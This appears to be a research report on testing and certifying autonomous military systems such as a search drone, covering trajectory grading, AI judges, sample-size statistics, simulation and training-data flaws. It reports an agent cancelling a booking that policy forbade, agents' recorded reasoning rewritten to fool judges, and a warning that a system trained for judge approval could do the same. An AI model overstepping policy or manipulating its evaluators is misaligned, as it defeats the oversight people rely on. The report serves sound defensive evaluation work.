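A more serious problem is that tests designed for people don't check qualities that people can be assumed to have. Porter and colleagues give the example of a sixteen-year-old's driving test. The examiner needs only a short eye test and some driving, because a person of that age has years of practice at seeing and moving and presumably wants to stay alive. A self-driving car could pass the same test without any of these qualities. Porter and colleagues therefore advise testers to identify what the human test leaves out and test the machine for each of those things. Good average performance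 is not enough either, since a machine could outperform most operators overall and still fail in a situation that no operator would find difficult.

Testers can narrow the question with task-based certification, in which they approve the machine for particular tasks and add others as evidence accumulates. Porter and colleagues compare this to the training of hospital doctors, who begin with less risky work under supervision. A machine could start the same way and record what it would have done if allowed to make riskier decisions. Testers might first certify the drone to follow a truck across open country with its radio working, and only later to search alone.

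This limits the harm a poor decision can do, but the Department acknowledges that grading a task can still be subjective, particularly when the task requires complex decisions. Certifying tasks separately could also fail to test how the system chooses between them. For example, a drone that searches and follows well might still stop searching too soon because it has settled on the wrong truck.

Rules of engagement, the orders on when and how a military may use force, offer a firmer standard where testers can turn them into computer checks. A program can search a flight log for any position inside a forbidden zone or any weapon release without an authorisation code. Richard and colleagues favour checks of this kind on sequences of actions because they still work when two acceptable runs differ in detail. An order to use no more force than necessary is much harder to turn into a program.

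Even precise rules can be too narrow or too strict. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) planted six types of fault in scripted runs of a customer-support system and checked the runs against eight rules. The checker caught every fault of four types and none of the other two, which no rule covered. An extra rule requiring a set sequence of steps caught all 50 faults of one of the two missed types. But it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real AI agent that the original rules had passed, perhaps because the agent took acceptable steps in a different order.

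*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) found that rule-based scoring was similarly strict for agents that carry out tasks on websites. The rules passed only 56% of the runs that experts considered successful.

Developers may learn to satisfy whichever standard testers choose without improving the machine. Porter and colleagues recommend measuring each aspect of performance in several ways, keeping the exact criteria from contractors, varying the test conditions, and judging the mission as a whole.

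### Two flights that both find the truck

Suppose commanders have forbidden the drone to fly within two kilometres of a hospital. On its first test flight, the drone goes round the zone and finds the truck after 31 minutes. On the second, it cuts across a corner of the zone and finds the truck after 24 minutes, with more fuel left. A tester who scores only time, fuel and success will rate the second flight higher. If developers then use those scores to train the drone, they will teach it to cross the zone.

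Trajectory grading means judging the whole sequence of observations, choices and actions in a run as well as its result. Richard and colleagues recommend it because final results can hide unsafe actions, wrong tools and steps taken in the wrong order. Here the position log is enough to fail the second flight, but it doesn't show why the drone entered the zone, and the repair depends on the cause.

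| Cause of the crossing | What testers would find in the records | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| Perception: jamming disturbed the satellite navigation | The drone's estimated position was outside the zone while the range's radar had it inside | Better navigation, or detection of jamming |
| Incomplete world model: nobody loaded the zone | The position was correct, but the map had no zone | A better way of getting orders into the map |
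| Reasoning: the software underestimated a crosswind | The map and position were correct, but the predicted path stayed outside the zone | Better prediction of the flight path |
| Selection: the planner gave the zone a small penalty | The software predicted the crossing and still gave that route the best score | New priorities, or an absolute ban |

Only the last of these is a bad choice by Sparrow and colleagues' definition. The crossing into the zone might even be defensible, for example if the drone swerved to avoid a helicopter with people on board. The position check would fail that flight too, and a person would have to decide whether to excuse it.

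The first flight needs the same scrutiny. Perhaps the drone had no zone on its map that day either, and went around only because the wind made that route easier to fly. Its visible actions would all be acceptable, but it would probably cross the zone when the wind changed. Porter and colleagues point out that bad decision rules sometimes succeed, just as good ones sometimes fail, so testers have to diagnose successes as well as failures.

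They also recommend measuring progress during a mission, just as American football statisticians count yards gained as well as points. A tester could record every five minutes how much of the valley the drone had searched. This measure follows each decision more closely than the final result does, so fewer other causes can obscure the decision's effect.

To detect that the first drone's route was lucky, testers need cognitive instrumentation, the Department of Defense's term for tools built into the machine that record its perception, reasoning and planning. Porter and colleagues want the machine to at least record its own inputs and outputs. Human observers can't record these well enough, because two situations they would describe in the same words may give the software quite different inputs.

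Recording the intermediate steps is more useful but depends on the design. If separate modules pass readable results to each other, engineers can record those results. In a large neural network, there is no obvious place to record from, because nobody knows in advance which internal numbers matter. The Department warns that recording can be expensive to engineer, may overwhelm testers with data, and may still not make an AI component understandable. Limits on space, weight and power also restrict what recording equipment a small drone can carry. If the software writes out its reasons in ordinary language, those reasons may not be what produced the action. Formal proof about an agent's reasons would be stronger evidence, where the design permits it.

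### AI judges of trajectories

Experts would need a long time to read the records of thousands of simulated flights, so many developers have a language model judge them instead. Researchers have mostly tested these judges on office and web tasks, which gives only indirect evidence of how well they judge military tasks.

Lù and colleagues had experts review 1,302 runs by web agents and compared their verdicts with those of 12 AI judges. According to the experts, about 30% of the runs that the most precise judge passed were failures. No judge was best on every kind of task. For the drone, a judge's ability to spot unwanted side effects matters more. The experts found side effects in fewer than 8% of the runs that one small model flagged for them.

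Im's study comes closest to the forbidden-zone case. In one run, a customer asks for a cancellation that the airline's policy doesn't allow, and the agent cancels the booking anyway. The conversation ends politely, and the AI judge passes the run. The study also shows that a judge's consistency is not evidence that it is right. Across 2,160 runs, the judge gave the same verdict twice in 98.2% of cases but agreed with the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one, in only 56.2%.

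Of the 120 runs that people had labelled, 11 contained a forbidden change to the database. The judge passed all 11, even when Im gave it the policy document. A stronger model passed six. With the policy document, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct runs.

A simple program that compared whether a task called for a change with whether one occurred also caught all 11. This result overstates the program's ability, because Im counted a change as forbidden only if the task had not called for one, which is what the program detects. A fairer comparison uses all 53 runs in which human labelers judged that the agent had wrongly acted or wrongly held back. The program caught 24 of them, and the versions of the smaller judge each caught six to nine.

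Some of these failures come from what the judge is shown and told to do. Mohammadi compared runs containing planted faults with the same runs without them. In each of four fault types that left the final reply unchanged, a judge that saw only the customer's request and that reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults. But it flagged the matching clean runs just as often, so it wasn't detecting the faults. When Mohammadi gave the same model the full record and told it to check each step, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 clean runs.

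This is good evidence for grading whole trajectories, although the faults were artificial and the runs were short. The step-by-step judge still missed most of the false promises that Mohammadi added to replies, and a smaller model given the same instructions flagged every clean run. False alarms matter more when real faults are rare. If 5% of runs were faulty, only about 9% of the alarms from the judge that saw just the request and reply would be correct.

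AI judges do better when they have a precise list of things to check. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), which tests agents against written specifications, a judge agreed with human verdicts on 96% of individual decisions. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of software-writing agents, reports strong agreement on narrow questions, such as whether an agent had damaged its working environment. Its judges struggled to decide whether an agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action through a long log. To write a precise list for a drone told to avoid undue risk, someone would still have to decide which risks are undue, which is the original difficulty.

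The wording of a rule can also change the verdict. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested whether language models acting as safety judges give the same verdict when a policy is reworded without changing its meaning. Four widely used models scored from 0.03 to 0.70 on its summary measure, and the paper describes a judge with the lowest score as essentially unsafe to rely on.

Judges are also open to manipulation. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested this by rewriting the reasoning that web agents had recorded while leaving their actions and observations unchanged. Across 800 runs, this raised the rate at which judges marked failed runs as successful by up to 90%. Inventing signs of progress worked better than changing the style. Giving the judges different instructions or more computing time reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. An enemy who could influence a system's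 written reasoning might exploit this weakness, and so might the system itself if developers trained it to earn a judge's approval.

Several of these experiments used small or older models. The best current models would probably make fewer mistakes, but their verdicts would still need checking against human verdicts on the particular kind of mission. Richard and colleagues consider AI judges better suited to exploration and to sorting cases for human attention than to certification. For the drone, a program could check every flight log to see whether it entered a forbidden zone, and an AI judge could pick out strange-looking flights for officers to review. The officers should also review some of the flights that the judge passed, because in the studies by Im and by Lù and colleagues, the judges passed many runs that people had failed.

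## How many tests are enough

Even with a sound way to judge each flight, testers can try the drone in only a small share of the situations it may meet. Suppose ten factors affect whether it finds the truck: light, wind, cloud, haze, vegetation, other traffic, the truck's colour, its speed, jamming strength and the number of enemy guns. If testers give each factor five settings, such as five wind speeds from calm to gale, there are 9,765,625 combinations. A computer that simulated one flight a minute, day and night, would need more than 18 years to try each combination once.

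The Department of Defense lists ten factors for weather alone, and estimates that an autonomous system could easily meet billions to trillions of combinations of conditions and scenarios. Aircraft designers also face many combinations, but they understand the physics well enough to test a wing at a few speeds and calculate what happens in between. Some machine-learning components have no comparable theory behind them, so good results in light haze and heavy haze do not guarantee a good result in moderate haze.

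### Letting a few cases stand for many

Software testers have long used equivalence classes to reduce the number of cases. They divide the possible inputs into groups that the system should treat alike, and test one member of each group. If a drone must head home when its fuel falls below 30%, testers can test it with 60% of its fuel left and skip the test at 80%. Boundary testing adds cases at the edges of the classes, such as 29%, 30% and 31%, because programmers often make mistakes there.

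Combinatorial designs deal with factors that act together. Ten factors with five settings each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of settings, for 1,125 in all. A single flight covers 45 of these combinations, one for each pair, such as strong wind with haze and haze with a grey truck. A well-chosen set of fewer than 50 flights can therefore cover all 1,125. Covering every combination of three settings takes at least 125 flights.

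Cutting nearly ten million flights to fifty is safe only if each failure depends on just one or two factors. If the drone fails only when haze, a low sun and a grey truck coincide, a design that covers only pairs of conditions may miss the failure. The assumption works well for much conventional software, but Richard and colleagues point out that nobody has validated it for agentic systems.

Testers must also control the factors, which is difficult when the system chooses its own sources of information. Suppose the drone requests data from a ground radar in haze but relies on its camera in clear air. Changing the haze then also changes the information the drone has, so testers cannot attribute a difference in results to the haze alone.

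Equivalence classes have a similar weakness, which Richard and colleagues illustrate with an invented system that recommends how to allocate forces. The system proposes moving a maintenance unit from one support area to another, and also moving the unit that screens the main attacking force an hour before the attack, which would leave that force exposed when it is most vulnerable. A test design may class both proposals as unit reassignments and test only one, in which case the system passes if the tested proposal is the one to move the maintenance unit.

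An experienced officer would probably have put the two proposals in different classes, but testers would still have to think of every distinction that matters in plans the system composes itself. The range of permissible behaviour that Richard and colleagues propose could exclude every plan that removes protection from a force about to attack. This would catch the dangerous proposal, but only if someone had already recognised the danger.

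### The zero-failure calculation

Testers can use coverage to see which situations they have tried, but not to estimate how often the system will fail in service. For that estimate, they need trials drawn at random from the conditions of real use.

Suppose the drone fails on a proportion p of such flights. If the flights are independent, the probability that n of them all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants to show that failures are rarer than 1 in 1,000 can ask how many successes in a row would be surprising if the rate were exactly 1 in 1,000. By convention, 95% confidence means that the run of successes would then have a probability of 5% or less:

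0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

To claim with 95% confidence that a drone fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 flights, a tester needs 2,995 flights without a failure. Dividing three by the failure rate gives a good approximation, so a claim of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such flights and a claim of 1 in a million takes about three million. The 95% means that a tester who always followed this method would pass a drone with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular drone is good enough.

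The method also rejects many good machines. A drone that fails once in 2,000 flights is twice as reliable as required, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 flights without a failure. A drone that fails once in 10,000 flights would still fail the test about a quarter of the time. Testers can allow one failure, but they then need about 4,740 flights. They must decide this in advance, because a team that keeps flying until the results meet the standard will pass bad drones more than 5% of the time.

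The fifty flights of a combinatorial design cannot count towards the 2,995, because the design tests gales as often as light breezes. The calculation is valid only if gales appear as often as they will in service. Most test programmes need both kinds of trial.

### Kalra and Paddock's driving calculation

The best-known use of this calculation is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report on how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars did no worse, testers would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

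Measuring a failure rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. If self-driving cars were about as safe as human drivers, testers would have to wait for 96 deaths to estimate the cars' death rate to within 20%, which would take about 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Safer cars would take even longer, because testers would have fewer failures to count. Testing for more common events takes less driving. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car did at least as well.

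These figures assume that nothing is known about a car except its mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system safety mailing list, a researcher who had reworked the problem objected that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions. Engineers therefore have some confidence in the vehicle before they drive it, and the researcher wanted to calculate how much the driving adds to that confidence.

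Suppose earlier evidence makes a test team 90% sure that the drone fails only once in 10,000 flights, but leaves a 10% chance that a hidden flaw makes it fail once in 500. After 1,000 flights without a failure, the team can be 98% sure that the drone has the lower failure rate. A team that started out 50% sure would reach 87%. This method makes better use of engineering evidence, but someone has to defend the starting figure, and for a new kind of weapon there may be little to base it on.

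The same researcher still found the simpler kind of check useful. If a claim fails even on the generous assumption that nothing changes between the trials and real use, there is too little evidence to support it.

### Trials that share a cause

Test flights are rarely independent. A team might fly the drone a hundred times in one day, with the same weather, map and starting software. If the drone fails on one flight in ten when there is haze, and never otherwise, a hundred flights would almost certainly reveal the fault on a hazy day but could not reveal it on a clear one. A team that made 3,000 flights over thirty days would have sampled the weather only thirty times.

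Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ, between the results within a group. It is 0 when the results are unrelated and 1 when they are always the same. If n runs fall into groups of m, they are worth about this many independent runs:

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

In the haze example, ρ is about 0.1 as long as hazy days are rare. The 3,000 flights in groups of 100 are then equivalent to about 275 independent flights (3,000 ÷ 10.9).

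| Arrangement of 3,000 clean runs (ρ = 0.1 within a group) | Equivalent independent runs | Failure rate shown, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Every run independent | 3,000 | Below 1 in 1,000 |
| 300 groups of 10 | 1,579 | Below about 1 in 530 |
| 30 groups of 100 | 275 | Below about 1 in 92 |
| One group of 3,000 | 10 | Below about 1 in 4 |

The last two columns are approximate because the exact loss depends on how the failures cluster. But the loss is large, and extra flights on the same days would do little to reduce it. At this correlation, one day's flights never provide more information than ten independent flights, however many the team makes. The team would learn more by flying on other days and in other valleys.

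If no flight fails, the pass-or-fail results also can't show whether failures would cluster. Testers have to estimate the correlation from a measurement that varies between flights, such as the time the drone takes to find the truck, or rely on judgement.

Richard and colleagues warn that correlated errors can make even a sound estimate look more precise than it is. The notes that some planners keep are another source of correlation. Testers can erase these notes between trials, but troops may use a system that keeps them.

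### Long runs and repeated runs

Each flight contains many choices, so small error rates add up. If a planner gets each step right 99% of the time and any error ruins the run, a run of 50 steps succeeds with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. For 99% of such runs to succeed, the planner could make only about one error in 5,000 steps. A supplier who reports accuracy per step can therefore make a system sound much more reliable than it will be on a mission.

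Real runs do not follow this formula exactly. A drone that takes a wrong turn may correct its course, or it may end up somewhere that makes the next choice harder. Richard and colleagues cite studies of long tasks in which agents failed because small mistakes and changes of strategy accumulated, rather than because of one wrong answer. Testers cannot predict such effects from single-step results, so they have to run whole missions.

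Testers also have to run the same mission several times. Richard and colleagues imagine two military staffs who give the same problem to the same planning system and get different plans after different delays, although neither staff has made a mistake. Testers can measure this variation by repeating a task with the same model, settings, tools and starting memory. They can then treat a later difference as a real change only if it is larger than this baseline variation. Developers often neglect this. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that, for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating AI agents, the reported effects were smaller than the variation between runs.

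The best evidence on how much AI agents vary comes from civilian tasks. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models tried 165 general-assistant tasks, which involved web browsing and handling files, and 26 requests from simulated airline customers. Each model attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and introduced faults into the agents' tools.

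The study measured the consistency of outcomes on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeeded. A model scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times out of five. Average scores were low for every model, including the newest. Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months, but the study's overall measure of reliability improved only slightly. That improvement was moderate on the airline requests and very small on the general-assistant tasks.

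Most models performed well despite faulty tools and changed formats. Many did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning, which matters for any system that takes orders in ordinary language. The models tended to choose the same kinds of action on each attempt but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to do a task.

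The study has limits as evidence about military systems. Rabanser and colleagues used only two sets of tasks, ran each with a single supporting program, and chose their own way to combine their measures into one score. Five attempts are too few to measure rare failures. They also set the models' randomness to zero where they could, so agents in ordinary use may vary more. Newer models may be more consistent.

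Even so, the results are a strong reason to distrust a single successful demonstration. An agent that succeeds on 80% of its attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once in five tries but has only a 33% chance of succeeding all five times.

With a fixed number of test runs, a team can repeat each situation more often only by testing fewer situations. For example, 3,000 simulated drone flights could cover 3,000 situations once each or 600 situations five times each. Testing each situation once gives a better estimate of the overall failure rate, because results from repeats of the same situation are correlated. Repeats show whether the drone always fails in a situation or only occasionally, which helps engineers find the cause.

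### Simulated and mixed trials

Few test programmes could afford thousands of real flights, so most of the flights have to be simulated. A simulated drone can also crash repeatedly without destroying anything. The Department of Defense distinguishes three kinds of trial:

- Live: real equipment operates in real surroundings.
- Virtual: real people operate simulated equipment.
- Constructive: simulated people operate simulated equipment.

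Testers can combine live, virtual and constructive elements in one trial. For example, a real drone might fly over a test range while a computer adds an enemy gun to its sensor data and an operator in a simulator answers its messages. The drone then faces real wind and a simulated threat that cannot shoot it down. The Department of Defense recommends beginning with mostly constructive trials and adding virtual and live elements as the system matures.

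Testers can also install the software in a substitute aircraft. The Department of Defense suggests progressing from simulated physics to a small, cheap drone such as the RQ-23A TigerShark, then to the X-62A VISTA, a fighter used for experiments, and finally to the aircraft intended for service. This exposes faults before they damage an expensive prototype. Some results may not carry over, because the aircraft handle differently and have different sensors.

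Simulation has practical limits too. Some decision software works properly only in real time, so speeding up the simulation makes the results less realistic. Detailed models of terrain and movement slow the computer down, while simpler ones leave out effects that may matter. Contractors may also withhold the software, or the documents testers need to connect it to a simulator, unless the contract requires them to provide both.

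Three million simulated flights without a failure would satisfy the zero-failure calculation for a rate of 1 in a million, but the result would apply only to the simulated valley. If the simulator's haze is too thin, every flight has the same error, and running more flights will not remove it. The Department of Defense therefore treats simulation as a complement to live testing, not a replacement for it.

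### Checking the simulator

To validate a simulator, testers compare its predictions with live trials. They first look for the factors that most affect the simulated results, often by fitting a simpler statistical model to the simulator's output. They then fly the real drone at selected settings of those factors and look for patterns in the differences between simulated and live results. If the simulator overestimates the drone's performance whenever the light is poor, for instance, its camera model may be wrong.

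The Department of Defense advises comparing the spread of simulated and live results as well as their averages. Suppose the drone recognises the truck at an average distance of 900 metres in simulation and in live flights. The simulated distances range from 850 to 950 metres, but the live ones range from 300 to 1,500. The averages are the same, but the simulation didn't reproduce any of the flights on which the drone recognised the truck dangerously late.

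Validating the simulator raises the same sample-size problem. If 50 independent live flights all match its predictions, the zero-failure calculation gives 95% confidence only that the simulator is wrong on fewer than about 6% of such flights. That is weak support for a claim about failures that occur once in 1,000 flights.

Testers also have the least live evidence where they rely on simulation most. For example, they simulate an attack by modern air defences because they cannot stage one safely, so they have no live result to compare with the simulation. They can check parts of the simulator separately, such as by comparing its images of hazy scenes with real photographs and its jamming with measurements from a test range. These checks are worth doing, but a simulator with accurate parts may still misrepresent the whole encounter.

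A simulator may also be good enough for one purpose but not for another. One that predicts fuel use accurately may be useless for judging whether the drone can tell two trucks apart. The Department of Defense recommends that testers use independent, government-owned simulators so that the developer's interests do not influence the result. It also recommends updating the models as the system and its surroundings change. When testers can run only a few live trials, they can use simulation to predict which ones would be most informative.

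### Automated search for failures

Random simulated flights mostly repeat situations that the drone handles easily, so testers also use programs that look for harder ones. In automatic domain randomization, a program varies conditions such as lighting, terrain and sensor noise within ranges that the testers set. It produces far more situations than people could write by hand, including some that nobody would have thought of. The Department of Defense warns that choosing realistic ranges takes expert knowledge and that biased ranges can distort the results.

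Boundary search uses the results of earlier runs to choose later ones. The program simulates a batch of flights and looks for points where a small change in conditions greatly changes the outcome. If the drone finds the truck when visibility is 4 kilometres but loses it at 3.5, the program simulates more flights between those values. After several rounds, testers have a rough map of where the drone stops working, and they can test the real drone at a few points along that boundary. Older boundary testing took its boundaries from the specification, but this method can also find ones that nobody specified, if the simulator represents them.

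The failures found in this way do not give a failure rate. If 400 of 1,000 flights in a search end in failure, the drone does not have a failure rate of 40%, because the program chose flights that were likely to fail. To calculate the rate in service, testers need to know how common each situation will be:

failure rate = sum over all situations of (how often the situation occurs × how often the drone fails in it)

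Suppose a search shows that the drone loses track of the truck half the time when the truck drives through dust towards a low sun. If these conditions occur on one flight in 2,000, the weakness adds 1 in 4,000 to the overall failure rate. If the force flies mostly at dawn over dry country and meets them on one flight in ten, the weakness adds 1 in 20, even though the search results are the same.

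Testers can sometimes correct for the way the program chose its flights by weighting each failure according to how likely its situation is in service, relative to how likely the program was to choose it. This is called importance sampling. However, many search programs do not record the necessary probabilities, and nobody can be sure how common a situation will be in war. An enemy who learned about the drone's weakness could start moving trucks at dawn. Testers therefore have good reason to take any repeatable failure seriously, even if it looks rare in peacetime.

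A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret. The drone may be sound, or its faults may lie outside the chosen ranges or depend on something the simulator leaves out.

When a search finds faults and engineers repair them, testers can track the system's progress with performance growth curves. They count events such as losses of control or incorrect decisions over time, fit a trend, and predict when the system will be good enough. The Department of Defense cautions that an unsuitable statistical model gives unreliable predictions, and that most models ignore changes in the environment. A curve may also improve only because the team has moved on to easier flights. Each repair also changes the drone, so the team cannot count earlier clean flights towards the 2,995 unless it can show that the repair left the relevant behaviour unchanged.

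## Systems built from data

After engineers repair a hand-written route planner, they can read the lines they changed and work out what else those lines affect. They can't do this with a recogniser that learned from photographs to spot trucks. Its behaviour depends on a neural network that may have hundreds of millions of weights, and no single weight stands for a wheel or a windscreen.

Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018), in *Safely Entering the Deep*, examined how carmakers could check such networks and found that two techniques in the industry's safety standard, source-code review and exhaustive coverage testing, did not apply. Testers can still verify a recogniser against an overall requirement, such as finding 95% of trucks at 800 metres, but they have no written description of a truck to compare with the network line by line. Mathematicians can prove some narrow properties of neural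 networks, but somebody has to state the property first.

The training pictures take the place of that description. If every truck in them is on a road, the engineers have in effect, unintentionally, specified a truck as something that is on a road. The Department of Defense gives the example of a self-driving vehicle that might stop whenever its camera picks up a certain shade of red, because the network learned the colour of stop signs and not their shape. Nobody would find this fault by reading the program. Testers therefore have to examine the data as well, and treat a change of training data as a change to the system.

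### The vehicle or the ground around it

A recogniser can score well for the wrong reason. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested for this in synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds pictures of the ground from radar echoes. For more than 25 years, researchers have measured radar recognisers on MSTAR, a public set of images of ten military vehicles, and modern networks identify the right vehicle about 99% of the time. Shaya removed the vehicle by blanking out the middle of every training and test image, leaving only a narrow frame of ground. The network still identified the right vehicle 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

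By 2005, other researchers had traced this effect to backgrounds that the training and test images shared. Shaya investigated whether newer data had removed it. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced the collection Shaya used, which shows 40 types of civilian vehicle in five realistic settings. Shaya trained networks on images from two simple settings, sandstone and bare soil, and tested them on factory, urban and woodland scenes.

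| What the network could see | Correct in the training scenes | Correct in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Ground only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

The ground in the images helped the network in familiar places but caused errors elsewhere, so hiding it improved the results in new scenes, though not enough to be useful. The "vehicle only" images still included a little ground around each vehicle, which may have affected those results too.

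A network that other researchers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images matched Shaya's main network on whole images from familiar scenes. With the vehicle removed, it was four to six points more accurate, so it depended more on the ground. A tester who compared only the usual scores would have rated the two networks as equals. Shaya tried few networks and trained each in only one way, so another method might narrow the difference. But the check takes only two extra training runs, and a test team could reasonably require it of any supplier.

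### Wrong labels and leaked answers

People label both the training images and the test images, and the test labels are the oracle. In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) checked every frame of a public set of 33,771 images for training drones and ground vehicles to find landmines on the surface. They found mines without labels, labels without mines and badly placed outlines. In the test images from a new location, the codes for the two types of mine were swapped.

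The detectors' score, average precision, rises when a detector finds more of the objects and gives fewer false alarms. Correcting the labels raised the scores of one family of detectors by 14.6 to 19.6 points out of 100 in familiar surroundings. In the new location, correcting the two codes raised the average score by about 25 points, although the detectors' predictions had not changed. Judged by the original labels, the detectors would have seemed to perform poorly in new places.

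Label errors can also inflate a system's test score. If the people who label the training and test sets overlook every mine half hidden by grass, the detector learns to ignore such mines, and the test counts each miss as correct. A second team can find these errors by labelling a sample independently, but the Department of Defense notes that accurate military labelling takes expert knowledge, and experts have little time for it.

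Leakage is a different fault, in which information from the test data reaches the system during training. It happens easily with video, because two frames a fraction of a second apart are almost identical. If developers divide the frames at random, one may go into the training set and the other into the test set, so the recogniser can succeed by memorising the training frames. Radar images of one vehicle from neighbouring angles cause the same problem, which is why Shaya kept to the official divisions of the data. One of those divisions is itself random, so the score of about 91% that Shaya's network achieved on it is probably somewhat too high.

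Lekhak and colleagues cite an earlier landmine study in which accuracy was 99.3% when the researchers had used some of the test data in training, and 71.5% when they had used none of it. Developers can avoid most of this leakage by splitting training and test data by place, date or mission. This is harder with ready-made models, because their makers may have trained them on any picture on the public internet. A test team can then be sure only that unpublished images are new to the model.

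### Conditions that the training data left out

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, published in December 2021, reports an early military case. Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program that performed well at first, on images from a sensor looking for a single missile at a slant. When it then received images from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was correct about 25% of the time.

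The 90% in the headline was the program's confidence in its own answers, not a test result or the testers' expectation. Simpson gave only round figures, so the case doesn't measure the problem, but it shows why a confidence score is a poor safeguard. Engineers call a recogniser calibrated if it is right nine times out of ten when it reports a confidence of 90%. They can check this on familiar images, but a good result there doesn't guarantee calibration on unfamiliar ones, where an operator would want a warning.

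In later experiments that gave better measurements, Shaya varied the angle at which the radar pointed down at the vehicles but kept the number of training images constant. Networks trained at a single angle were right 83% to 89% of the time at that angle. Accuracy averaged 57% at 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30 degrees, and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the training images over more angles did not help.

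Networks were worse at recognising a vehicle from an angle missing from its training images when other vehicles had images at that angle. Shaya trained networks on all 40 types at 15 degrees, but on only 30 of them at 60 degrees. At 60 degrees, the networks recognised the other ten types 9% of the time, compared with 22% when no type had training images at that angle. They labelled almost nine-tenths of the images of these ten types as one of the other 30, perhaps because they had learned to treat the steep view itself as a sign of those vehicles. A user would see a system that worked quite well at 60 degrees, with no hint that some of the names were wrong because training images were missing.

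Since the radar's angle is always known, Shaya suggests sending an image to a human analyst whenever the library has nothing close to that angle for a possible vehicle. The rule is sensible and easy to apply, but it works only for conditions that somebody measures, and no instrument measures whether a village is built in an unfamiliar style.

Results can also vary widely within one war. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) tested a ready-made classifier on 289 images of military vehicles from three public videos of the fighting in Ukraine. It was correct on 81% of the images from the first video, 45% from the second and 88% from the third. The sample is small, but an average across the three videos would not have described the results for any of them well.

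The same researchers also built a tool to help testers find what failures have in common. It groups test images by their surroundings and asks an AI model to describe each group, so a tester might learn that most errors come from snowy scenes. The tool picked out artificial disturbances the researchers had added to photographs of dogs. On military images, the descriptions of different groups overlapped, and the researchers concluded that people still have to do much of the work.

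Developers can recover some of the lost performance by adapting a detector to its new surroundings. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) improved average precision by 4% to 23% over detectors trained only on the original area. The US military planned for such adaptation in Project Maven, a programme that applies AI to drone video. IBTimes UK quotes its first director, Jack Shanahan, as saying that a real location could have more scrub, fewer buildings or unfamiliar animals, and so differ enough that the algorithm would need refining in the first five days. The refined algorithm would then differ slightly from the one that testers examined.

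Testers should also be careful about choosing between detectors based on their scores on familiar data. Lekhak and colleagues compared 35 versions of a detector, and the version that scored highest on familiar data did not score highest in a new location.

### Too few pictures of the enemy

Makers of self-driving cars can fill gaps in their data by driving more. As Defense One points out, armed forces find it much harder to photograph Chinese or Russian missile launchers from every side. They may have many overhead images but almost none from other angles. The Department of Defense adds that adversaries conceal their equipment and tactics and mislead observers, and that companies may refuse to share their data with government testers.

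Civilian data are so far a poor substitute for military data. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight kinds of detector, all trained on civilian images, on 3,316 unpublished video frames of people and vehicles at military sites in France and Norway. The detectors only had to tell people from vehicles, not tanks from vans, yet the best average precision was 29.3%. On small objects seen from the air, no detector reached 10% on a stricter version of the score.

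Extra training on civilian drone footage improved detection from the air but worsened it from the ground. One detector's score rose from 17.5% to 27.1% on aerial frames and fell from 26.9% to 18.9% on ground-level frames. The scores somewhat understate the detectors' usefulness, because some detectors lost marks for drawing boxes that left out a tank's gun barrel. All the aerial frames came from France and all the ground-level ones from Norway, so the study can't separate the effect of viewpoint from that of location. Even so, the gap is wide enough to support the researchers' conclusion that developers still need military training data.

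Many developers use synthetic data, here meaning images that a computer generates or alters. For example, *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) deals with converting ordinary colour images into infrared ones. It notes that real infrared collections differ substantially from one another, and that images vary even within a collection, so an artificial image that resembles one collection may not resemble another.

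Synthetic images are riskier in a test than in training. They show only what their makers knew about the enemy's equipment, and if one generator produces both the training and test images, a recogniser can pass by learning the generator's quirks. The Department of Defense lists the credibility of synthetic data among its open problems. A test team with a few dozen real pictures of a launcher would probably do best to keep them all for the test.

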